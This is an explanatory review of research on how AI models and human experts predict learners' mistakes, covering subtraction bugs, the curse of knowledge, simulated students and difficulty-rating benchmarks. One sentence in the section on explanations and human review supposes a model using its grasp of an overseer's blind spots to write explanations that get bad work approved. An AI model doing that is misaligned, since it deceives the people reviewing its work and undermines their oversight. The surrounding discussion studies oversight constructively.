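# How well capable AI models predict the errors and misunderstandings of less capable people

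## What it means to predict someone else's mistakes

Experts who work with people who know less about their subject have to guess where those people will go wrong. Teachers do it when they choose an example, and engineers do it when they write a manual. AI models now do it too, because they explain things to less knowledgeable people, who often have to check the models' work. Researchers in education, psychology and computer science have studied this skill, but their experiments often measure different things.

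A pupil asked to subtract 125 from 182 writes 63 instead of 57. In each column she has taken the smaller digit from the larger (5 − 2 = 3 in the units, 8 − 2 = 6 in the tens, 1 − 1 = 0 in the hundreds), so she never borrows. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) uses this problem to show how a pupil might answer a teacher's correction. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, listed the error as "Smaller-From-Larger", and it was by a wide margin the most common systematic error in his data.

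### Six abilities

"Predicting her mistake" could mean any of these:

- ranking questions by how many people will fail them, for instance expecting more pupils to miss 182 − 125 than 185 − 122, which needs no borrowing;
- diagnosing the rule behind an error, by working back from 63 to what she did in each column;
- reproducing a misconception from a description of it, by applying her rule to a new problem and getting the answer she would get;
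- predicting the error without a description, by looking at 182 − 125 and expecting 63;
- responding to correction as she would, which might mean arguing;
- predicting what an explanation or a review will achieve, such as whether a given explanation will change her method, or whether she would tick a classmate's 63 as correct.

A model can be good at predicting which questions pupils will find hard but bad at predicting which wrong answers they will choose. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models role-play classes of American pupils on 631 questions from a national mathematics test. The best combination of models, all from Google's Gemma family, produced success rates that correlated with those of real pupils at up to 0.82. But the simulated pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31 to 47% of questions, depending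 on the model. Guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

Diagnosing a rule and applying one are also separate skills. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turned 101 documented misconceptions into small programs that compute the exact wrong answer each one gives. Three open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-80B-Think and gpt-oss-120b) solved 68.5% of the problems correctly on average. When they saw one of a student's mistakes and had to predict the same student's answer to a differently worded problem, the average fell to 49.3%. With a description of the misconception in place of the example, it was 47.5%. The description removes the need for diagnosis, and it raised Llama's score from 34.6% to 39.6%, but it lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 56.9% to 48.8%. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the exact scores matter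 less here than the description's opposite effects on these two models.

A model can't predict people's mistakes just by looking at its own. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared models with first-year physics students on questions about relative motion. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs on one version of a question that 87% of the students got right.

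A single answer does not show how a student responds to correction. In examples from Do and colleagues, one pupil sticks to 63 and asks why she can't subtract the smaller digit from the larger, while another says at once that the answer is 57, with no sign of having understood why. Most evaluations of simulated students (language models instructed or trained to answer and converse as a learner would) have compared their output with that of real students. Do and colleagues object that this cannot distinguish a simulator that keeps to a misconception from one that works out the right answer as soon as anyone hints at a mistake. They try to tell the two apart with their Selective Flip Score, which compares how often a simulated student corrects itself after relevant feedback with how often it does so after irrelevant or vague feedback.

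Newer evidence suggests that conversation is harder. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) collected moments when a simulated third-grader showed more skill at subtraction than its assigned profile allowed, then put the same teacher's questions to several models again. GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile in 61.7% of trials when given only the question, and in 70 to 90% when also given the earlier conversation. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than the rates themselves, which don't show how often the model fails in general because it had already failed once in these cases.

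### Misconceptions and slips

A misconception is a systematic wrong rule or belief that produces predictable errors. A slip is a careless error, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5 despite knowing the answer is 4, and experts make them too.

The clearest account of the difference between predicting which problems someone will miss and predicting their wrong answers comes from work on school arithmetic around 1980, which borrowed the word "bug" from programming. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) defined a bug as a precise faulty variant of the correct procedure. Attributing a bug to a pupil therefore means predicting both which problems she will miss and the digits she will write. VanLehn's example is a pupil who has trouble borrowing across a zero. That loose description is enough to predict that she will miss 305 − 117 and get 315 − 117 right. If we also know that she skips the zero and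 borrows from the hundreds instead, we can predict that her answer to 305 − 117 will be 98 (it should be 188). The loose description is good enough for ranking questions, but not for writing a tempting wrong option for a test.

VanLehn reported a computer analysis of 1,147 subtraction tests in which only some of the pupils' errors could be explained as systematic in this sense. About 10% of the tests had no errors, 20% had slips only, and 33% had errors that one or more bugs could explain, sometimes with slips as well. The program could not explain the remaining 37%, although it had a catalogue of 128 bugs to choose from. Bugs were also unstable. They came and went within short periods, sometimes in the middle of a test, and one bug could replace another with no teaching in between. Some of the failures of any predictor, human or machine, must come from this instability, because a pupil's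 earlier errors then give little evidence of what the pupil will do next.

### Why a matching answer is weak evidence

Different rules can lead to the same wrong answer. The table shows the results of applying four rules from VanLehn's glossary, and the correct method, to two problems.

| What the pupil does when the top digit is too small | 80 − 27 | 182 − 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows correctly | 53 | 57 |
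| Subtracts the smaller digit from the larger | 67 | 63 |
| Writes the bottom digit if the top digit is 0, and otherwise borrows correctly | 67 | 57 |
| Adds ten to the top digit but takes nothing from the next column | 63 | 67 |
| Writes 0 in that column | 60 | 60 |

A model can correctly predict a pupil's mistake while assuming the wrong rule behind it. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so she answers 67 to 80 − 27. A model could predict that answer by assuming that she borrows correctly except when the top digit is zero, where she just writes the bottom digit. It would then predict that she will get 182 − 125 right, but she will write 63. The two mistakes also call for different teaching, because a pupil with the first needs to learn what borrowing is for, while a pupil with the second already borrows and goes wrong only at zeros.

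Seeing more of a learner's answers helps narrow down the possible misunderstandings, and the correct answers are as useful as the wrong ones. A diagnosis task in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) gives a learner's answers to eight subtraction problems, and the smaller-from-larger rule reproduces all eight. The only two correct answers are to the two problems that need no borrowing. Carelessness would not explain this pattern. Neither would trouble with zeros, because three of the wrong answers are to problems without a zero. To pass, the AI agent has to state the rule, and "a borrowing problem" earns no credit.

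The same difficulty arises in training. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on algebra solutions containing misconceptions. Models that saw only the final wrong answers did not acquire the misconception, however many examples they saw. They needed the intermediate steps, which show where the error occurs.

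In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose that a simulated student should apply its misconception wherever it is relevant and otherwise perform at its supposed level. Its errors and explanations should also trace back to that misconception across similar problems and over a conversation. They argue that this is inherently difficult because a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits keep shaping its imitation of a novice. They call this the competence paradox. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to measure how much the problem affects simulations in practice.

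Their conditions for simulation also apply to prediction more generally. A faithful prediction matches which errors people make, how often and why they make them, and how they respond to correction. Few uses need all four. Knowing how often people make errors is enough for a test designer who wants to order questions by difficulty, but not for a tutor.

### One pupil or many

Smaller-From-Larger on its own accounted for 103 of the 375 tests in which VanLehn's analysis found bugs. It is an excellent prediction of the most common systematic error in a school, but applied to one pupil who makes systematic errors, it is right 27% of the time. The analysis produced 134 different diagnoses, counting combinations of bugs, and 99 of them appeared only once.

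Predicting the mistakes of a population and predicting those of an individual need separate tests. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) ran both on the same four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B, using records of pupils' work on an online mathematics platform. In the population tests, the best model picked the harder of two problems 68.6% of the time, and the best score for naming the most common wrong answer was 47.9%, compared with 35.8% for guessing. In the individual test, the models read a pupil's responses to at least 50 earlier problems and predicted whether the pupil would get the next one right. They scored between 52.3% and 56.2%, compared with 51.3% for answering "correct" every time.

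That comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers chose test problems with nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the models couldn't gain accuracy just by assuming that pupils usually succeed. Still, the result strongly suggests that the models got little out of the pupil's history. They could predict to some extent what pupils in general find difficult, but very little about what a particular pupil would do.

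### Three kinds of score

Suppose a model predicts the probability that each pupil will get a problem wrong. The model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often pupils answer wrongly. If it predicts a probability of 0.7 a hundred times, about seventy of those cases should end in a wrong answer. If only forty do, the model is poorly calibrated.

Discrimination is the ability to tell cases that will go wrong from those that will not. The usual score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the share of pairs of one failing and one succeeding pupil in which the model gave the failing pupil the higher risk. For example, a model might give risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two pupils who fail, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who succeed. The failing pupil has the higher risk in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so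 the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the individual task just described, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

A model can have either virtue without the other. In a class where 30% of pupils fail, a model that gives everybody a risk of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.5, because it has not told anyone apart. Conversely, if one halves all five risks in the example above, the AUROC stays at 0.83 whatever happens to the calibration. (Test designers also speak of the discrimination of a question, meaning how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones. Worden and colleagues use the word in that sense too, and it is a different quantity.)

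Rank correlation compares two orderings, which makes it the natural score for difficulty. The common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Say that 10, 25, 40 and 70% of pupils miss four questions, and the model expected 30, 20, 50 and 60%. It has swapped the two easiest questions and ordered the rest correctly, so the values of d are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The model was 20 percentage points out on the easiest question, and the score takes no account of that beyond the swap. The 0.82 that Acquaye and colleagues obtained has the same limitation: simulated classes could reach it while failing far more often, or far less often, than real ones.

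None of these three scores reflects which wrong answer a person gives. To score that, researchers usually count exact matches, a method with the weakness shown in the table of subtraction rules.

### Explanations and human review

People who oversee AI systems often depend on the system's own explanation of what it has done. Such an explanation helps if it addresses what the particular reader would otherwise misunderstand, which the model has to predict. Like human experts, the model may predict this badly because of the curse of knowledge, the tendency of someone who knows a thing to overestimate how many others know it. For example, telling the pupil who wrote 63 to "remember to borrow" is accurate but may not help her, because her method never calls for borrowing. A model that could predict which errors an overseer will miss could use that ability to write explanations that prevent misunderstandings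 or ones that get bad work approved.

A reviewer may share the error they are supposed to catch. If the pupil marks a classmate's 63 as correct, her approval adds nothing. A system that could foresee such cases could send them to another reviewer or rely on the model's judgement instead, which helps when humans and the model err on different cases (complementarity). For this purpose a predictor has to be good at spotting failures, and it can have high overall accuracy without being so. In the experiment by Worden and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 85.4% of pupils' right answers but only 12.6% of their wrong ones. Applied to a reviewer who judges 90 cases in 100 correctly, a predictor with those rates would be right about the reviewer in roughly 78 cases but would catch only about one of the ten mistakes.

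## How human experts misjudge what novices know

Psychologists had studied the curse of knowledge in individual judgements since the 1970s, but its name comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, took the phrase from their colleague Robin Hogarth. They wanted to test economists' common assumption that a well-informed buyer or seller can work out what a less-informed one will think.

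The assumption looks safe, because the better-informed person has all the information the other person has. Say X is a company's earnings for the year, I₀ is what the public knows, and I₁ is the same information plus the actual earnings. The public's best forecast is E(X | I₀). Someone who holds I₁ and wants to predict that forecast should ignore the extra information and arrive at E(X | I₀) too, a rule known as the law of iterated expectations. Camerer and colleagues modelled the curse as a failure to do this:

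predicted forecast = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

When w is 0, the informed person has no bias, and when w is 1, they act as if everybody knew the actual figure. For example, the public might expect earnings of $3 a share when the true figure is $4. If an informed person guesses that the public expects $3.40, w is 0.4, because the guess is 40% of the way from $3 to $4.

### Traders who knew the answer

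In the first stage of the experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies, each with ten years of earnings, and predicted the earnings for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine students received the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in. They traded an asset that paid out the average prediction of the original 51, so letting the true figure influence their estimates could cost them money. Prices still settled between that average prediction and the true earnings.

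One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to its report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. To a reader who knows the 1980 figure, that looks like a clue everyone must have noticed, even though it is one detail among many to anyone else.

Another 31 students guessed the first group's average without knowing the 1980 earnings, and their guesses scattered around the right value. The bias therefore came from the extra knowledge, not from a general difficulty in guessing what other students think.

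Camerer and colleagues also had students make the informed guesses alone, outside a market. Nineteen of them earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen more were paid the same way and were told the right answer after each company. The feedback made no detectable difference, but with only thirteen people judging eight companies each, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Trading cut the bias by about half on average, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders seemed to know this about themselves, and they made slightly more than their share of bids and offers.

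### Too high on average, or in the wrong order

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge is a game that Elizabeth Newton studied at Stanford in 1990. One person tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table, and another tried to name it. According to *The Curse of Knowledge* (Heath and Heath, 2006), listeners named 3 of the 120 songs (2.5%), while the tappers had predicted 50%. Listeners had to identify each song from the taps alone, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads.

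Newton's figures compare the average predicted success rate with the average actual rate. They don't show whether the tappers could tell which songs would be easier to recognise, and three successes are too few to test this well.

In the first experiment in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answer to each, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through the list three times. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the same questions to measure their difficulty, and got 44% right on average.

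| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the estimators answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate of others' success | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation of estimates with real success rates | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Tullis and Feder call the third row calibration. This use of the word is narrower than usual, because an estimator could get the average exactly right and still be wrong about every question. The last row measures how well the students told easy questions from hard ones.

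Both scores got slightly worse with learning. Most of the overestimate was already there in the first round, when the students had seen each answer once, just before estimating. In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half the questions. Their estimates were almost exactly right on average for questions whose answers they never saw. For the other questions, the estimates were about 6 percentage points too high in the first round and 10 in the third.

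But seeing the answers made the students better at ranking the questions, raising the correlation by about 0.1. Tullis and Feder argue that the answer is itself a clue, since a question is probably hard if its answer is a name that few people have heard. So someone who knows the answers may overestimate what other people know and still rank the questions better than someone who doesn't. The students' rankings also got slightly worse over the rounds for questions whose answers they never saw, so repetition may account for some of the decline in the first experiment.

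The size of the curse of knowledge varies widely between tasks, and some early estimates were too high. In an experiment by Birch and Bloom (2007), a girl leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to another while she is out. Participants estimated the probability that the girl would look first in each of four containers. Those who knew where the violin had gone gave that container a higher probability than those who didn't, provided it was a plausible place for her to look. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven experiments with large samples that could not reliably reproduce the result. It estimated the true effect at less than half the original size.

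Evidence beyond that experiment also suggests that experts overestimate what novices know. *Political polarization* reviews earlier studies, with examples including lawyers who may overestimate what jurors know about memory research, doctors who overestimate their patients' medical knowledge, and safety inspectors who assume that site supervisors already know the best practices.

### Why knowledge gets in the way

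One explanation is that people can't set aside what they know. They start from their own point of view and adjust for the other person's ignorance, but not enough. Studies of hindsight suggest that people do this even when the less-informed person is their own earlier self. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's coming visit to the Soviet Union, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After learning what had happened, they tried to recall their estimates, and remembered them as closer to the actual outcomes than they had been.

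Another explanation is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. When an answer comes to mind easily, people assume the question itself is easy. Birch and colleagues (2017) found evidence for this that the first explanation can't account for. Students who had seen some questions earlier, without the answers, thought that more of their peers would know the answers to those questions. These students had no answers to set aside and were only familiar with the questions.

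Tullis and Feder favour a third account, at least for the ranking of questions. Before people learn an answer, their own experience is a good guide to how others will do: if a question took them a long time or defeated them, it will probably defeat others. After they have learned it, their own success no longer carries that information. The students in the first experiment seemed to realise this and relied less on their own experience in later rounds, but they had nothing better to replace it with. (The same problem arises for a language model that can answer nearly every question it has to rate.)

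Their fourth experiment tested this account on 352 students, who first studied some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. Half then answered each question before estimating how many others would know it, which drew attention to their own knowledge. Their own experience had a weight of 0.55 in their estimates, compared with 0.48 for students who estimated first. The two groups ranked the questions by difficulty about equally well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. Tullis and Feder conclude that people estimate poorly because they lack good clues about others, not because they rely too much on themselves. This goes slightly beyond the data. As a predictor of real difficulty, the students' own experience deserved a weight of only about 0.35, so both groups still relied on it too much, and the experiment does not show what would happen if they stopped. Tullis and Feder also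 say they can't tell from their results why people overestimate what others know.

Experts may also overlook the steps in a skill, a problem that doesn't arise with trivia. An adult working out 182 − 125 compares the digits in each column, decides whether to borrow, reduces the next digit and remembers having done so. With practice these steps become automatic, and the adult may no longer notice them individually. An adult who doesn't notice a step is unlikely to expect a beginner to get it wrong.

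### The expert blind spot

Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to do an unfamiliar task. One task was using voicemail on a mobile phone, at a time when few people had mobile phones. Experts underestimated the time more than less experienced people did, and people with intermediate experience predicted best. Prompts designed to correct the underestimate, such as asking people to recall their own first attempts, did not correct it in experts.

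The intermediate group may have done well because they knew the task but still noticed the steps that experts do automatically. They could equally have done well because they had been beginners more recently and remembered it better.

Teachers can also misjudge which problems beginners find harder. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, asked 105 mathematics teachers to rank problems by how hard pupils would find them. Some problems were equations, and others put the same kind of calculation into words. For example, a pupil might have to solve 4x + 6 = 50, or work out the price of a ticket when four tickets and a $6 booking fee cost $50. Many teachers expected the equation to be easier, because they saw the word problem as an equation that pupils must first translate from words. But beginners often do better on the word problem.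 They can take 6 from 50 and divide by 4 without any algebra, whereas to solve the equation they have to read notation they have only just started learning.

High-school teachers had the most mathematical training but made the least accurate predictions, while middle-school teachers made the most accurate ones. Nathan and Koedinger suggested that the high-school teachers had an "expert blind spot": they knew mathematical notation so well that they couldn't see how hard it is to learn.

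There are other possible reasons. Textbooks usually present equations first and word problems afterwards as applications, and high-school teachers may have absorbed that order. Middle-school teachers also work every day with pupils who are just starting algebra. Nathan and Petrosino (2003) studied trainee teachers, whose beliefs were less likely to come from classroom experience, and found that those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that pupils must master equations before word problems. This makes the blind spot a more plausible explanation, although people who choose to study advanced mathematics may have learned algebra differently from others.

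### From wrong answers to faulty rules

A teacher who correctly ranks problems by difficulty may still be unable to predict what a pupil will write. Brown and Burton (1978) addressed this in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* by representing subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in a column, deciding whether to borrow, and borrowing from the next column. Replacing one procedure with a faulty version simulates a pupil with that fault, and running the network gives that pupil's answer to any problem, including those the pupil gets right despite the fault.

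Their program BUGGY turned this into a game for trainee teachers. It chose a bug and answered the trainee's subtraction problems as a pupil with that bug would. When trainees said they had worked out the bug, BUGGY gave them new problems to answer as the pupil would, which is a stricter test than describing the error in words.

Choosing good problems was a large part of the skill. A trainee who poses only problems like 80 − 27, 60 − 34 and 90 − 15 can't tell whether the pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger or goes wrong only at zeros. A problem without zeros, such as 182 − 125, would show which. Brown and Burton saw players settle on a rule too early, after seeing only problems that fitted it. After a session with BUGGY, trainee teachers were better at finding the pattern in pupils' errors.

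The imaginary pupils in the game BUGGY were more consistent than real pupils, whose bugs VanLehn later found come and go. A trainee who does well at the game has learned to reason about faulty procedures, but will still see many tests where no single procedure explains the pupil's answers.

### How well tutors follow a pupil's thinking

A tutor working with one pupil has far better evidence than someone estimating what strangers know, because the tutor can ask questions, watch the pupil work and notice hesitation. One-to-one tutoring may work because tutors use this evidence to find out what the pupil has misunderstood.

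Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) tested the idea in *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?*, with tutors who were teaching pupils about the human circulatory system. The tutors had some success at judging how much of the correct account a pupil had grasped, but were very poor at working out what the pupil believed instead. Suppose a pupil thinks that blood travels from the heart to the body and back in a single loop, with no separate trip to the lungs. A tutor may notice that the pupil never mentions the lungs and assume the pupil's account is incomplete, without realising that it is a complete but different one. If the tutor then adds a fact about the lungs, the pupil may still believe in the single loop.

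Tutors may not be trying to work out exactly what a student misunderstands. Putnam (1987) watched experienced teachers tutor children in addition and found that they rarely built a detailed model of a child's errors before acting. They mostly followed a planned sequence of topics and adjusted it when the child struggled.

It is also unclear how much a detailed diagnosis helps. Sleeman and colleagues (1989) helped pupils who made systematic errors in algebra either by addressing each pupil's particular error or by teaching the correct method again. Both approaches worked better than no help, but neither was clearly better. A tutor may therefore be able to correct a misconception without identifying it, at least when the subject is a procedure that can be shown again from the beginning.

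Knowing the likely wrong answer seems to matter more in science lessons. Sadler and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms*, gave the same multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and 9,556 of their pupils. The teachers answered each question and picked the wrong answer they expected pupils to choose most often. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, pupils gained much more over the year if their teacher could identify it than if the teacher knew only the right answer. On questions without one, the teacher's knowledge of the subject alone was associated with larger gains.

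The study was observational, so it does not prove that knowing the common errors caused the gains. Teachers who know them might be better teachers in general. But better teaching in general should help on both types of question, and the extra benefit appeared on questions that involve a common misconception.

Teachers are much better at judging which of their pupils are ahead and which are behind. Hoge and Coladarci (1989) reviewed 16 studies that compared teachers' judgements of pupils' achievement with test results, and found a median correlation of 0.66. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) combined 75 studies and found an average correlation of 0.63, which means the judgements account for roughly 40% of the variation in pupils' scores. This shows that teachers learn a lot about their pupils from months of contact.

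Tullis and Feder's students, who achieved about 0.5, were ranking questions for strangers, while the teachers were ranking pupils they knew, so the two figures should not be compared. The teachers' figure also doesn't mean that they know how high their pupils will score or what their pupils get wrong.

### What makes predictions better

Telling people about the curse of knowledge does not get rid of it. Tullis and Feder cite experiments in which neither explicit warnings nor instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective worked. Rewards and penalties did not help in a study of accounting decisions either, which agrees with what Camerer and colleagues found.

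Changing how people make their estimates has had mixed results. When Tullis and Feder's students no longer had to answer each question before estimating, their overestimates stopped growing from round to round, but their estimates were still 6 or 7 points higher for questions shown with the correct answers. In the fourth experiment, which compared the two procedures directly, studying an answer three times led to much larger overestimates with both procedures, and estimating first reduced the effect only slightly.

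Information about how learners think has done more to help experts judge what novices know. Carpenter, Fennema and colleagues (1989) ran a randomised experiment with 40 first-grade teachers, half of whom attended a summer workshop on research into how young children solve addition and subtraction problems. The workshop did not tell them how to teach. Over the following year, these teachers listened more to how their pupils reached their answers and knew more about the methods individual pupils used than the other teachers did. Their pupils also did better at problem solving. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between teachers who already differ in what they know. But the workshop also changed the lessons, so we can't attribute the pupils' gains to better prediction alone.

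Teachers also judge pupils more accurately when they know which test researchers will compare their judgements with, according to the analysis by Südkamp and colleagues.

Feedback did nothing for the students who guessed company forecasts but seemed to help the trainees who played BUGGY, perhaps because the feedback contained different information. Learning that the average forecast for one company was $3.40 helps little in guessing the forecast for the next. A BUGGY player can use a pupil's wrong answer to 182 − 125 to rule out a theory of what the pupil is doing, then choose the next problem to test whatever theory is left. No experiment has compared the two kinds of feedback on the same task, so this explanation is a guess.

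Testing some novices is often easier than improving an expert's guesses. If 100 people from the right population answer a question, the standard error of their success rate is at most 5 percentage points. Tullis and Feder's students overestimated success rates by 9 to 12 points on average across all 40 questions, and their errors on individual questions were often larger. Testing even 25 novices would give a standard error of at most 10 points without a tendency to overestimate, and their wrong answers would show which mistakes are common.

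## Estimating how hard people will find a question

Exam boards usually find out how hard a new question is by adding it, unscored, to a real exam. This can take months, and test-takers may pass the question on to others. A model that could estimate difficulty from the text alone would save much of this work. It would have to estimate difficulty for a particular population, because a question like 182 − 125 is hard for many seven-year-olds but easy for an accountant.

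### The Rasch model

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of people who get it wrong, but this changes with the group taking the test. Test designers therefore often use the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, which puts people and questions on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a record of who answered which questions correctly.

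The table applies the formula to two questions, one of difficulty −1 and one of difficulty +1.

| | Chance on the easier question | Chance on the harder question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of ability 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Solver of ability 5 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |

If 100 such students try both questions, about 27 will fail the easier one and 73 the harder one. If the solver tries 100 questions of each kind, it will probably fail none of the easier ones and about two of the harder ones. Its own results are therefore little help in estimating what students find hard.

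The example also favors the solver, because the Rasch model gives each question the same difficulty for everybody. It can't represent a question that is easy for people and hard for a language model, or the reverse. If such questions are common, even the solver's rare failures will be a poor guide to which questions people find hard.

### Asking models for a rating

Models have read a great deal about what people find difficult, so they don't have to rely on their own results to estimate difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, could use this knowledge. It used exam questions whose difficulty was known from real test-takers: 667 from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 793 from Cambridge tests of English reading, and 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 mathematics questions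 from the SAT, an American college admission test. The SAT questions were rated only as easy, medium or hard, while the others had numerical difficulty scores.

Each model rated the difficulty of questions as an observer, with the correct answers provided, and also answered the questions itself as a test-taker.

The observers' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the questions' actual difficulty. The last two rows of the table come from a variation in which the models were also told to imagine being students.

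| | USMLE | Cambridge | SAT reading | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1, averaged over imagined students | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, averaged over imagined students | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 about 90%, yet GPT-4.1 was better at ranking them by difficulty on every exam except the medical one. Weak models ranked them much worse than either. Llama 2 7B, which got most of the non-medical questions wrong, scored 0.04. Some competence in a subject seems necessary for judging how hard its questions are, but beyond a certain point, more competence did not reliably help.

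The stronger models' ratings also clustered at the easy end of the scale. These models overestimated the students, as people who know an answer tend to do.

The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the students' results. This limits the benefit of averaging their ratings, which cancels only the errors that the models don't share. When Li and colleagues combined the best models' ratings of the SAT mathematics questions, the correlation rose from 0.56 with one model to 0.66 with 14, then fell as they added weaker ones. On the medical questions, the correlation began to fall almost as soon as they added models.

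Newer models also agree closely with one another. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) compared three sets of AI difficulty ratings for programming exam problems, including one from Claude Opus 4.8, and found correlations of about 0.93 between them, although on only 12 problems. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related task, diagnosing why students had gone wrong in mathematics tutoring. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with a panel of human raters at between 0.52 and 0.60 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but agreed far more with one another. The human raters had agreed with each other at only 0.59 before discussing their answers, so the models did about as well as a person. Still, the models' agreement with one another made them look more accurate than they were.

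### The models as test-takers

Li and colleagues also treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model to their answers. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with the human ones at between 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

The medical result is an extreme case of the problem with the strong solver. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were ones that over 90% of the models could answer, so the models' answers can't show which of these are hardest for people.

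Li and colleagues conclude that the models' own results predict human difficulty even less well than their ratings do. This is true compared with the better models' ratings, but the four correlations for the models' own results average 0.28, the same as the typical model achieved by rating the questions.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they themselves got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. The test is poorly suited to supporting Li and colleagues' conclusion that models can't foresee their own errors, because the models had seen the correct answer when they rated each question and weren't asked how likely they were to fail. A model that judged perfectly what students find hard would still score badly if its own mistakes were on questions students find easy.

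### Imagining a student

Li and colleagues also told the models to act as a weak, average or strong student. This made almost no difference to the models' answers. GPT-5 got 97.6% of the SAT reading questions right without a role and 97.8% when told to act as a weak student.

The roles were more useful for rating difficulty. No single role helped reliably, but averaging a model's ratings over the different roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. The average correlation across all models rose from 0.28 to 0.35.

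Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful simulation of students. That is plausible, since the same models could not answer like weak students. Asking each model the same number of times without assigning it a role would be a good check.

Another reason for the gain on the SAT questions may be the coarse rating scale. A model that can only answer "easy", "medium" or "hard", and calls most questions easy, can't rank the easy ones against each other. Averaging several such answers produces values in between. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 gained just as much on the Cambridge questions, which it rated from 1 to 100.

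Whatever the reason, the result weakens the study's pessimistic conclusion. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 shrank from 0.10 to 0.04, which means that much of GPT-5's apparent weakness came from relying on a single rating. It's also unclear how low 0.47 is, because no human experts rated the same questions. Tullis and Feder's students reached about 0.5, but they ranked trivia questions, which may be easier or harder to rank than exam questions.

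### Tests on newer models

Li and colleagues published their study in a conference volume in July 2026, but the newest model they tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025. Tests on later models have had mixed results.

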